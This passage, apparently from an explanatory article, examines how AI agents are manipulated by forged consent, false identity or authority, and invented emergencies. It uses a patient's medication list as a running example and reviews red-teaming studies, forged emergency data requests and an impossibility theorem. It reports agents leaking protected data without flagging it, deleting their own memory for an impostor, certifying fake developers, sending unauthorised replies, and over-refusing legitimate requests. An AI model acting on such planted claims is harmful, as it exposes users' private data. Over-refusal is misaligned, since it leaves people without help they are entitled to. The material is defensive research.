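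Fei and colleagues measured the effect on Progent, a security program that uses the user's request to decide which actions the agent may take. In their test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and the agent had also read an attacker's notice giving a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay. When Progent worked from a summary written by a frontier model, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and 59% with another. It never allowed this when it worked from the user's own words. The summarising models often flagged planted instructions as suspicious, but they rarely flagged a false account number, which looks like any other account number.

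The same could happen to Lena. If a stranger writes that she has agreed to send her medication list and her agent's software later compacts the session, the sentence may end up labeled as hers. Her agent then couldn't tell who wrote it, however carefully it read. The system as a whole has still misattributed the sentence, because it had evidence of the source when the message arrived and failed to keep it.

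### When better reading would not help

Other forgeries contain no sign that they are false. Suppose the intake coordinator emails from the clinic's domain to say that Lena agreed at the front desk that morning to share the list. If she did agree, the clinic should have the list. But he could have sent the same message if she hadn't, just as a stranger could have sent the physiotherapist's message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no policy can avoid both wrongly sharing and wrongly withholding in such a case.

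The forged email threads in the adaptive test combine the two errors. The assistant had evidence that the quoted message came inside a stranger's email, so it committed misattribution when it took the message for an instruction from its user. If it had kept track of the source, it would have correctly concluded that the sender was presenting what looked like an earlier message from the user. The user might still have written that message, since people often reply below an earlier email to remind the other party of what they agreed.

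An assistant could stop all such forgeries by ignoring any permission that arrives in someone else's email, but it would also ignore genuine permissions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a travel refund request that mentions the department head's approval. If that approval is real, ignoring it delays a legitimate refund.

If the coordinator quotes an email from Lena and her agent can read her sent messages, the agent can check whether she sent it. Finding the email would confirm that she wrote the words, but not that the permission still applies. If the email isn't there, the coordinator's claim is less credible but could still be true, because Lena may have deleted the message or written from another account. The agent can't make this check if he says that she agreed in person.

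The agent can also ask for confirmation, but this helps only if the requester can't supply the answer. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has compromised the agent cannot also produce the approval. They recount two failures from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which people tried to subvert working agents. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested it in the same conversation, who was not the agent's owner. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email but tried to verify their owner by asking the owner's Discord account, which might itself have been compromised, to confirm that it was genuine.

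Sometimes the agent produces the false approval. Many websites show a consent screen before they give an outside company access to a user's account, and they treat a click from the user's signed-in session as the user's decision. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, found that a two-sentence note on a web page could lead a browser agent to click "approve" for access that the user's task had never mentioned. Even after the model was told that only the user's task can authorise such access, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen succeeded. The agent could compare the note with its task, but the website received only a click from the right account, which didn't show whether the account's owner had agreed.

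## False identity, role and authority

The coordinator who asked for Lena's medication list claimed a position at her clinic as well as her consent. Suppose he signs his message Daniel Moss. His request then depends on three claims besides consent:

- identity: the writer is Daniel Moss;
- role: Daniel Moss is the clinic's intake coordinator;
- entitlement: an intake coordinator may have Lena's medication list for this appointment.

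Each claim can be true while the next is false. The requester may really be called Daniel Moss but have left the clinic last year. A current coordinator may have no reason to request medication lists, because the clinic's physiotherapists ask about medication themselves. A login can support the name and a staff directory can support the job, but the entitlement depends on the clinic's rules and on what Lena has delegated. "Authority" can mean either a position or a permission, which makes it easy to mistake proof of one for proof of the other.

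### A real employee with no right to the list

Even a clinician may have no right to Lena's list. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) presents an access policy for a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, including doctors, nurses, billing staff and patients. Under this policy, a doctor may read a patient's chart only if the clinic has assigned that patient to her. She also can't use her medical role while acting in an administrative one.

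The researchers paired every person with every document. Excluding one public document, 602 pairs involved someone whose role the document allowed. The policy still refused 367 of them because the person had no assigned relationship with whoever the document described. That proportion reflects how the researchers built the clinic, so it can't be used as an estimate for real clinics. But it shows how many access decisions can depend on more than a person's role.

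An agent can't work out the missing rule by reading the document. Thornton and colleagues asked six models, one of them in two configurations, to label each document with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. The models matched the reference sensitivity label on 78% to 86% of documents, but the exact set of permitted roles on only 23% to 80%. One person wrote the reference labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, 13 to 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed.

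A medication list is obviously medical, but it doesn't show whether this clinic lets its coordinators see such lists. Someone at the clinic has to decide that. Models make mistakes even where a law has settled the question. On 214 cases drawn from court rulings under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the most accurate model answered 87.8% correctly, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

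### Testing each claim separately

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models check all three claims when they have the evidence to do so. The models acted as assistants for fictional Swiss organisations, including a hospital with a patient portal. Their instructions contained three people's records, named the logged-in user, and forbade sharing a person's data with anyone except that person or a representative registered in their record.

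Some requests came from genuine representatives and others from users with no registration. Some users claimed to be the representative while logged in under another name, and some genuine representatives had no right to health data. The table shows how often each model disclosed the protected data with its reasoning mode on. The last column counts only disclosures of a diagnosis.

| Model | Genuine representative | Not registered | Name contradicts login | No right to health data |
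|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 52% | 33% | 57% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 28% | 91% | 42% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 94% | 62% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 6% | 72% | 59% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 81% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 32B usually noticed when a user had no registration, so testing only that case would have made it look fairly safe. But it accepted most users whose stated name contradicted their login. With reasoning, it also gave diagnoses to 59% of the representatives whose registration excluded health data, compared with 2% without reasoning. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3 8B check names, because the model explained the mismatch away.

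Gemma 4 31B served every genuine representative and made none of the three errors. A freely available model can therefore distinguish identity, role and entitlement when its instructions contain all the relevant facts. Lena's agent has a harder task because it lacks the clinic's login records and staff rules.

An agent may also check identity in one conversation and fail to do so in the next. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an attacker on the chat service Discord changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel they had already used, the agent noticed that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to obey. The attacker then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and configuration. The researchers suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's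 standing instructions, so that it can compare IDs in every channel.

Agents often fail to check suspicious claims even when they can. In the confidence tricks staged by He and colleagues, attackers posed as people the user trusted. On the Chinese-language tasks, the 11 models verified an average of about 14.5% of suspicious claims. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but attackers still obtained money or credentials from it in 75.0% of tasks. GPT-6 checked only 13.8% but had the lowest loss rate, which the researchers attribute to general caution.

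A generally cautious model can turn away honest requesters. GPT-5.4, which had the second-lowest loss rate on those tasks, refused 45.0% of legitimate requests from real contacts. The effect of a claimed position may depend on language. Attacks in workplace settings succeeded in 31.7% of Chinese-language tasks and 65.0% of English-language ones.

### A test that the model sets and marks itself

An agent that can't check Moss's identity might try questioning him. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested this approach with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The researchers told each model that the person writing had helped to develop it. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked the models for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user.

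Claude declined, saying it had nothing authoritative to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but said good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded "cannot verify". The other three set a test, marked it and accepted the claimant as a developer. Qwen welcomed him back to the team and offered to help with the codebase. Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers from public information about each family of models, along with detailed engineering explanations.

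The procedure is circular. Write M for the model, Q for its questions and A for the claimant's answers:

- M chooses Q according to its own idea of what a developer would know;
- the claimant replies with A;
- M judges A by that same idea and concludes that the claimant is a developer.

The model never checks an employee record, a login or anything else outside the conversation. Mistral asked the claimant about an undisclosed dataset and private details of its own deployment, but it had no record of the correct answers, so it could judge only whether the replies sounded like a developer's. More obscure questions would not help, because the model could not check those answers either. Even a correct answer would show only that the claimant knew it, and he could have learned it from a leaked document, a colleague or another model.

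Lena's agent would have the same problem if it asked Moss how the clinic prepares for a first session. A fluent reply would show only that he, or a chatbot he had consulted, knew something about physiotherapy clinics. Asking for the time of Lena's appointment would be a better test, since the agent could check his answer against her calendar. But anyone who had seen the booking could pass, including an employee with no right to see her medication list.

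Abbas and Xu found that false certification did not widen access. When asked, Qwen and Mistral both answered that the new status did not change what they would disclose or do. Llama kept refusing requests for server names, internal addresses and passwords. It began claiming that it could see its own internal settings, but some of what it described did not match the computer it was running on. A model can therefore misidentify someone and still correctly judge what information that person may have.

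This is only partly reassuring, because Qwen's and Mistral's predictions about their own behaviour are weaker evidence than a test of it. The models were also ordinary chat assistants, probably with no confidential developer data to release. Lena's agent does hold her list, and if she has authorised it to share whatever her treating clinician needs, mistaking someone else for that clinician could lead directly to disclosure. Abbas and Xu warn that software might also save a model's verdict to memory, where a later step would treat it as established, though they did not observe this.

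The study is qualitative and reports one outcome for each of five models, with no repeated trials or failure rates. It therefore shows that self-issued authentication can happen, but not how often.

### "Required for compliance"

A requester can also claim to be entitled to data because some procedure requires it. Moss might write that the clinic's audit rules require a full medication list before any first visit. *The Claws in Plain Sight* tests such claims with a business task in which a model drafts material for a product offer. Each prompt included a fictional person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with an output form that had places for such details. Most prompts also had a memo from an untrusted source asking for those details.

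The researchers used six levels of pressure. The lowest had no memo, only blank fields in the form. Higher levels presented the details as required inputs, then warned that leaving them out would block the launch or cause an audit failure. At the highest level, a supposed compliance lead overrode any instruction to omit them.

They combined these with four levels of privacy instruction. The weakest contained no visible rule, the next asked the model to minimise data, and the third prohibited sending the four details without authorisation. The strictest prohibited sending them for this purpose and to this destination, and ranked the policy above memos and claims of authority. Five models received each combination once, for 120 calls in total. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which a model copied at least one protected detail into its output.

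| Model | No visible rule | Minimise data | Details prohibited | Strictest rule | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
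| All five models | 66.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

Disclosure fell from 66.7% with no visible rule to 26.7% under the strictest one. The researchers counted disclosures as violations even when the models couldn't see the rule, so the higher figure measures how much the models overshared without being told not to. When the prompt included a rule, models broke it in 40 of 90 sessions. The strictest wording stopped both DeepSeek models from disclosing any data, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed data as often as it had with no visible rule.

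The benchmark separates access to data from permission to send it. Write d for a piece of data, s for its source, p for the purpose, r for the destination and f for the field in the output. A violation occurs when all three of these conditions hold:

- d is in the model's context;
- the model puts d into f;
- allow(s, d, p, r, f) is false, meaning that the policy does not permit this use.

The last condition can still be true when the agent is able to read d. Lena's agent may read her medication list to remind her when to take a tablet, but that doesn't allow it to copy the list into the notes box of a booking form. Ordinary tool permissions control whether the agent may use the form, but not what it may write there. The researchers propose that software outside the model check each field before anything is sent.

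When a model disclosed any of the four details, it usually disclosed most of them, with an average of 3.25 across the 60 leaking sessions. The accompanying text often gave no warning. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never mentioned that they were making an exception to a rule, so a reviewer who read only their explanations could have missed all of those leaks.

The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers captured the output locally, so nothing reached an outside recipient. Each model had only six sessions at each policy level, so one session changes a model's rate at that level by 16.7 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate is partly an artefact, because the software could recover usable output from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the rest as non-leaks. If only the usable responses were counted, its rate would be 36% (five of 14).

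The benchmark also doesn't show how much the claim of authority contributed. Its reported results don't separate disclosure by pressure level, and a model may fill in an empty field labelled "income" even without any claim of authority. This could help explain the contrast with the frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which almost always kept to a written policy but were answering probing questions rather than completing a form.

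### How much difference a claim makes

To isolate the effect of a claim, Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, prepared ten records in three versions with identical data, one marked confidential, one unmarked and one marked as fit for public sharing. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 copied protected values into a message to another agent was on average 80 percentage points higher with the public label than with no label. GPT-5.6 Terra copied none in any version.

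Most of the change in Claude Sonnet 5 was in whether it passed on the record at all. Ten records in one set-up can't support a general estimate, but a short label asserting entitlement clearly can have a large effect on some models' behavior, even when nobody claims a false identity.

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, compared matched messages with and without a claimed official role. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B was preparing a briefing with help from another agent, which asked it to release the document without the user's approval. The first agent requested the unauthorised release in all 60 cases with the claimed role and all 60 without it, so the test could not detect any increase caused by the claim. *MemArena* (2026) had a similar problem when it tested people falsely claiming to be a device's owner or to have the owner's permission,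 because its two models already disclosed 94% to 99% of the protected facts without any such claim. Neither result is evidence that false claims of identity or authority are harmless.

Boots found that unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7% when the other agent cited an earlier agreement as a reason to release the document. The agent had really agreed to help prepare a draft, and the software had authenticated the other agent. Both versions of the other agent's message wrongly marked the release as approved, so they differed only in the suggestion that the earlier agreement supported the release.

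In a separate comparison, showing the agent where each report had come from raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Instructions to check the evidence and the scope of the user's permission, together with trusted validation results, lowered it to 15.0%. These figures come from one small model, but they show that it could be told who was asking and still misjudge what that party was entitled to.

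Larger models can also give too much weight to a displayed identity. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested coordinating agents that each delegated work to four helpers, one of which had a harmful goal. The coordinator could see labels showing which helpers belonged to the coordinator's own model family. When the researchers reversed these labels, the share of tasks in which the coordinator obtained the harmful helper's response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. However, the sets of helpers also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole increase.

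The researchers then tried certifying the displayed identities as genuine, using Minimax-M3 as the coordinator in three agent programs. Certification could confirm which model had written a response, but not whether the response was safe to follow. On a 100-point scale, harm rose by 6.5 points in one program, 2.8 in another and a negligible 0.2 in the third. These increases are modest and rely on a language model's scoring, but certification did not make any of the programs safer.

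## Invented emergencies and appeals to harm

Suppose the next message about Lena's medication list comes from someone who says he is an emergency department doctor. He writes that Lena has collapsed and that he needs to know within minutes whether she takes blood thinners. He doesn't claim that she agreed to share the list, because she is unconscious, and he has nothing to do with the physiotherapy booking. If his story is true, the agent should answer him anyway.

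Forged consent and false authority make a disclosure appear to meet the usual conditions. In an emergency, those conditions no longer apply, and privacy laws in the United States and Europe include exceptions for emergencies. An agent that refused every request citing an emergency would therefore be applying the wrong norm.

### What the law permits

American law generally forbids email and other communications providers to disclose the contents of their customers' messages. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, better known as the Stored Communications Act, makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose messages related to an emergency to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that the emergency involves "danger of death or serious physical injury" and requires disclosure without delay. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary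 disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) contains a matching exception for customer records.

The original 2001 exceptions required a provider to "reasonably" believe that the danger was "immediate". Congress later dropped both words, so the test is now whether the provider sincerely believed there was an emergency. Congress also required the Attorney General to report each year how many accounts' messages the Justice Department had obtained this way. These reports give lawmakers some oversight of real officials, but they would not include an impostor's requests.

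HIPAA has a similar rule for the hospitals, insurers and other organisations it covers. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), they may disclose health information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to do so. An organisation is presumed to have acted in good faith if it relied on a credible statement by someone with apparent knowledge or authority. The US health department (HHS) says in *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat* that its enforcement office would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that a patient poses such a threat.

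The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, allows the use of personal data when this is necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the person concerned or of someone else. Britain's version of the law keeps this ground. According to *Vital interests*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, the ground does not apply if a less intrusive method would reasonably protect the person. It also does not cover health data if the person is capable of giving consent, even if they refuse. The EU's official commentary, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, says that organisations should in principle rely on another person's vital interests only when they clearly have no other legal basis.

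The American rules apply to communications providers and health organisations, not to a patient's own agent. They are still good evidence of what people accept in an emergency, and Lena's agent could adopt some of their limits. A doctor treating her for a collapse may need to know whether she takes blood thinners, but he does not need her insurance number or home address. If the agent disclosed only what the claimed emergency required, someone who invented an emergency would at least learn less.

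The other limits depend on facts that the requester supplies. He says he is a doctor, and so able to help, and that Lena is unconscious, which makes her unable to consent and explains in advance why she won't reply if her agent messages her. Her silence would then seem to confirm his story, although she might be in a meeting with her phone off. The American "good faith" tests don't solve this, because they depend on what the discloser believed. They protect a hospital that honestly believed a false story, but the patient's information has still gone to the wrong person.

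### The stakes calculation

An agent might try to handle such claims by weighing the possible outcomes. Write q for the chance that the claim is true, B for the benefit of disclosing if it is true, and L for the harm of disclosing if it is false. Disclosure has the better expected outcome if

qB > (1 − q)L.

Suppose the agent is very sceptical and gives the supposed doctor a 1% chance of telling the truth, so q = 0.01, and suppose L = 50 in arbitrary units. The right-hand side is then 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, so any claimed benefit above 4,950 justifies disclosure. That threshold is 99 times the harm of a leak, but most people would value Lena's life at far more than 99 times the privacy of her medication list.

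The requester chooses B, so if one story falls short, he can tell another in which more people will die. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. An agent can reason correctly from its own estimate of q and still let whoever makes the largest claim control the decision.

An example from 2024 shows a cruder version of this mistake. Bagdasarian and colleagues had an agent book a restaurant table, and the other party asked for the user's age, claiming that aliens were invading and the Earth's safety depended on the answer. In one response, the model accepted the story. It called revealing an age a small concession in the face of such a threat and concluded that sharing was necessary to achieve its goal, which it now took to be saving the Earth. The model compared B with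 L and left out q.

In another response to the same question, the agent refused. It pointed out that nobody needs a customer's age to book a table, and it described the message as a likely scam that used fear and urgency. A more careful calculation might have produced a worse answer. If L is only 1 and the agent gives the invasion a one-in-a-million chance of being real, any benefit above 999,999 still favors disclosure, and the value of humanity's survival is presumably higher than that. The question also included an explicit instruction to ignore privacy norms, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the emergency.

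### Lower credence for larger claims

A larger claim is more likely to be false, because large disasters are rarer than small ones and a liar can describe either with equal ease. So q should fall from 1% as the story grows, but this only helps if it falls quickly enough. The table compares three rules for q on claims of 100 or more, keeping L at 50.

| Chance that the claim is true | Expected benefit, qB | Claims that lead to disclosure |
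|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0.01 × B | Any above 4,950 |
| 1/√B | √B | Any above about 2,400 |
| 10/B | Always 10 | None |

Under the middle rule, the agent becomes more sceptical as claims grow, but a big enough claim still succeeds. Only the last rule removes the advantage of exaggerating, because it makes q inversely proportional to B.

This works well against the alien invasion story but less well against the supposed emergency doctor, because people do collapse and hospitals do need to know what medicines they take. An agent that gave his story a 30% chance of being true would disclose for any benefit above about 117. A sensible attacker would therefore avoid spectacular stories and choose the most serious emergency that is still ordinary. Agents could lower q for ordinary emergencies too once attackers began inventing them, but real doctors would then find it harder to get an answer.

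### Limits on the claimed benefit

A developer could instead cap B at, say, 1,000. With L at 50, the agent would disclose only if q exceeded 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The sceptical agent, with its 1% estimate, would refuse no matter how many lives the requester said were at risk.

The cap makes the agent ignore real differences in benefit. If disclosure would be worth 10,000 and the agent thinks the claim has a 2% chance of being true, the expected benefit is 200 against an expected harm of 49. The capped agent counts the expected benefit as 20 and refuses. A developer might reasonably accept that loss in return for protection against exaggeration. But the cap has no effect on a requester whose story is credible, or on one who persuades the agent to lower L, the harm of a wrongful disclosure. If he gets L down from 50 to 0.5, then even at q = 0.01 he needs a benefit of only 49.5.

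### A check that grows with the stakes

People who receive a frightening but doubtful message usually try to check it. An agent could do the same, and demand stronger evidence for more serious claims. A requester's best way around this is to say that there is no time to check.

To include time in the calculation, write d for the share of the benefit that would be lost while the agent checks. Suppose that the check is free and always gives the right answer. The expected results are:

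- disclosing at once: qB − (1 − q)L;
- checking first: q(1 − d)B.

Checking is better when (1 − q)L > qdB. With q = 0.01, L = 50 and a claimed benefit of 10,000, the agent should check unless the delay would destroy more than about half of the benefit. A call to the hospital's switchboard might take two minutes, and few real emergencies become hopeless in that time.

But the requester can influence this calculation too. If he raises the claimed benefit to 100,000, the agent should check only if the delay would reduce that benefit by less than about 5%. The larger his claim, the less checking the formula supports, which is the opposite of what the policy was meant to achieve. He can also supply d himself by saying that Lena has seconds left.

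A check that grows with the stakes therefore has to be set beforehand, not calculated from the requester's numbers, and the agent has to keep to it even when the story makes delay look terrible. Such a rule will sometimes delay help for a real patient when minutes matter. But a liar gains nothing by inventing a greater disaster unless he can also supply the evidence that satisfies the check.

### Pressure without a catastrophe

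Appeals to harm can also involve stakes less serious than a threat to life. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take its business elsewhere. Confirming serves the user's interests if the claim is true, but an attacker could invent the same claim to manipulate the assistant. They call this an attack on norm evaluation because it targets the agent's judgment of whether an action is legitimate, without changing the apparent facts about sender and permission.

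They tested such attacks separately from the adaptive consent attacks, again trying to get an email assistant to send a reply its user had not authorised. The attacking model could argue that silence would hurt the user, that other people were waiting, or that a good assistant would just deal with the matter. It was not allowed to invent consent, quotations, policies or a manager's approval. The attack succeeded only if the reply committed the user to something, so a bare acknowledgement such as "received" did not count.

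The attacks succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2 but only rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Forged consent had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost every scenario, so resisting one kind of manipulation evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. However, unlike in the forged-consent test, the assistant's instructions told it to check with the user whenever it was unsure, which gave it an easy way to decline.

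The 79.0% also does not measure how often appeals to harm succeed by themselves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that the attacking model did not reliably obey its restrictions, and that some of the successful emails relied partly on false claims that the user had agreed. They present the experiment as a qualitative investigation, not a definitive measurement.

One of their detailed examples shows an attack without invented consent. A user called Alex had asked for a summary of messages about conferences, and the attacker wanted the assistant to confirm that Alex would moderate a panel. The first email warned that Alex might lose the place, and the assistant only summarised it. When a later version added that Alex was in sessions all day, the assistant offered to send a confirmation but waited for permission. On the eighth attempt, the attacker provided a finished reply and presented sending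 it as a routine part of an assistant's job, and the assistant sent it.

The attacker didn't need a huge B, so a cap would have made no difference. The message made asking Alex seem burdensome and made the reply seem too routine to need permission, which lowered the apparent L. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the facts in the message as accurate and attribute the failure to the assistant's judgment of what was appropriate. But the assistant had only the sender's word that Alex was unavailable, and that claim helped persuade it to go beyond summarising and offer a reply. An appeal to harm usually includes at least one factual claim that the agent can't check.

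Another example suggests why an attacker might prefer pressure to crude claims of permission. The attacker's emails asked an assistant to confirm a room booking for a user called Jordan. The assistant came closest to acting when one email said the team would lose the room within the hour, which broke the attacker's own rule against explicit deadlines. It wrote the reply and asked only for Jordan's approval. After further failures, the attacker falsely claimed that the assistant had a standing arrangement to handle such confirmations. The assistant answered that it had no record of one, and it was more guarded than before. The deadline had kept its attention on the room, but the false claim made it consider whether it was authorised to reply.

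### Forged emergency requests to technology companies

Human reviewers face the same problem when police ask technology companies for customer data. Investigators in the United States normally need a subpoena or a court-ordered warrant. In an emergency, they can instead send an emergency data request, stating that someone will be hurt or killed unless the company responds quickly. These requests largely bypass official review and need no court-approved documents, according to the cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security (2024). The company has to weigh the risk that delay will contribute to a death against the risk that the request is fake and a criminal will get the customer's details.

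Criminals have exploited this for years. TechSpot reports that in 2022 hackers used compromised law-enforcement credentials to trick companies into giving them user data. PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* also cites reports from that year of hackers using email accounts and websites associated with police departments. In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned companies of an increase in criminals advertising stolen government email accounts and offering help with forged requests.

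Some of the forgeries used the same kind of threat as Lena's supposed doctor. The FBI reports that in December 2023, criminals told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the companies provided the data immediately. The FBI says criminals understand the need for urgency and use it to cut short the analysis a request should receive. One seller charged $100 to teach people how to make such requests. According to Krebs on Security, another charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and promised refunds for failures.

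Companies usually comply with police requests. Verizon received more than 127,000 law-enforcement demands in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in about 90% of cases. That percentage covers all the demands, so the rate for emergencies alone may differ. Most of the demands may have been genuine, so the high rate doesn't show that Verizon was careless.

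Some technology companies use Kodex, a firm founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, to screen law-enforcement requests. Officials must register before sending a request, and Kodex gives a higher rating to those with a long record of valid requests. It also pools information, so what it learns from a forgery sent to one company can help protect the others. Donahue told Krebs on Security that 60 companies were routing all their law-enforcement requests through the service.

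Over 12 months, Kodex processed 1,597 emergency requests, and 485 of them, about 30%, failed a second level of verification. Some of those may have been genuine requests with missing information, so the fraud rate may be lower than 30%. If all 485 were false and the rest were true, an emergency request would have a 70% chance of being genuine, and the stakes calculation would favour immediate disclosure whenever the benefit exceeded about 43% of the possible harm. A reviewer who used only that calculation would approve nearly every request involving a threat to life, including the false ones. Kodex's second check let companies treat the 485 differently without deciding how much a life was worth.

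Reviewers can also catch forgeries by reading closely. PayPal refused a request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI recommends looking for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal references that don't fit the supposed sender, such as American legal language in a request from another country. If doubts remain, it advises contacting both the sender and the authority named as the source of the request. Contacting the authority is the more important check, because a reply to a stolen account goes to the thief.

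These defences also have weaknesses. Sellers of forged requests claim to have Kodex accounts, and some have shared redacted screenshots as evidence. Donahue replied that having an account doesn't mean its holder can send anything. He also described a hypothetical impostor who builds trust before asking for anything valuable. The impostor uses a hacked government address to ask a company to freeze an account, which reveals no information and looks like a small favour. Days or weeks later, he returns to ask for the money. Because the company has dealt with him before, it may give his new claim a higher q than a stranger's.

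## Why no policy can separate a true claim from an identical false one

Many of the false claims in the earlier experiments came with some sign that they were false, such as a consent message from the wrong account or a user's stated name that contradicted the login. Lena's agent gets no such sign when the intake coordinator emails from the clinic's own domain to say that she agreed at the front desk, because he could send the same email if she hadn't. In an appendix to their paper, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no agent can do well both when such a claim is true and when it is false. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to establish how often such situations arise.

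### The theorem

The proof needs five definitions:

- A state, w, is everything about the situation that bears on the decision, including facts the agent can't observe, such as what Lena said at the front desk.
- A verification configuration, V, is the set of checks available to the agent, together with its budget for running them.
- Verified evidence, z, is what those checks establish, and unverified information, u, is everything else that reaches the agent. In state w, the agent observes O(w) = (z(w), u(w)).
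- A policy, π, gives the probability of each action for every observation the agent could make.
- An indistinguishable pair is two states, g and b, with O(g) = O(b), where an action is appropriate in g (the good case) and wrong in b (the bad case).

For Lena's agent, z might contain her original request, the appointment in her calendar and the fact that the email came from the clinic's domain. The coordinator's statement that Lena agreed belongs to u. An attacker can put anything in u that doesn't contradict z.

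The theorem is that for every policy and every indistinguishable pair,

P(acting in b) + P(refusing in g) = 1.

The proof has three steps:

- The agent observes the same thing, (z, u), in both states.
- A policy depends only on what the agent observes, so the agent acts with the same probability, p, in both.
- Acting is the error in b, and its probability is p. Refusing is the error in g, and its probability is 1 − p. The two add up to 1.

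At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. An agent that sends the list 30% of the time will leak it in 30% of the cases where the claim is false and withhold it in 70% of the cases where the claim is true. A larger model, longer reasoning or better training can change how often the agent sends the list, but lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

The theorem still applies when the agent asks more questions, because the replies are part of what it observes before it decides. If the coordinator would give the same answers in both states, the agent still can't tell them apart. If the agent can reach Lena herself, she will say yes in one state and no in the other, so z will differ and the agent can distinguish the two states.

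### What the theorem leaves open

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem follows almost directly from how it defines an indistinguishable pair. They acknowledge that it doesn't establish that such pairs always exist, which depends on the checks available and the details of each deployment. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads), gives the example of an email asking for details of a stock-market listing. The request may be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if someone else did. An agent that can't tell who sent the email may face an indistinguishable pair. If the company's mail system labels senders reliably, the same model no longer faces that pair.

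Trusted verification can separate a true claim from an identical false one only if it checks the fact in dispute. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested models that received claims with and without formal proofs of authority. The tool that accepts such a proof cannot independently verify the claim behind it. If the coordinator signs his statement cryptographically, the signature shows that he made it, but he can sign a mistaken statement. A signature would still help Lena by excluding every stranger who can't produce one.

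The mathematics also can't determine which of the two states is good. That depends on a social norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that reasonable people disagree about some norms. If Lena and her clinic disagree about whether coordinators should see medication lists at all, they will also disagree about which of the agent's decisions were errors.

The title and abstract of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* claim more than the theorem proves. The abstract says that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked flow appears legitimate, or else a defender who tightens the norms will block legitimate flows. "Always" rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an agent that deals with all sorts of people by email. But suppose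 Lena's agent released medical data only through a portal where she had approved the recipient, and every clinician who treated her used it. An attacker could not then get the list by emailing a false story, and her clinicians would still receive it.

The abstract's term for the whole, "impossibility argument", is more accurate because the conclusion about real agents combines a theorem with a prediction that indistinguishable pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

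It is easy to take the paper as proving more than it does. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post from June, described it as one of two formal proofs that prompt injection cannot be fully solved. The other was *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), by Bhatt and colleagues, which does contain theorems, but about something different. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. A wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

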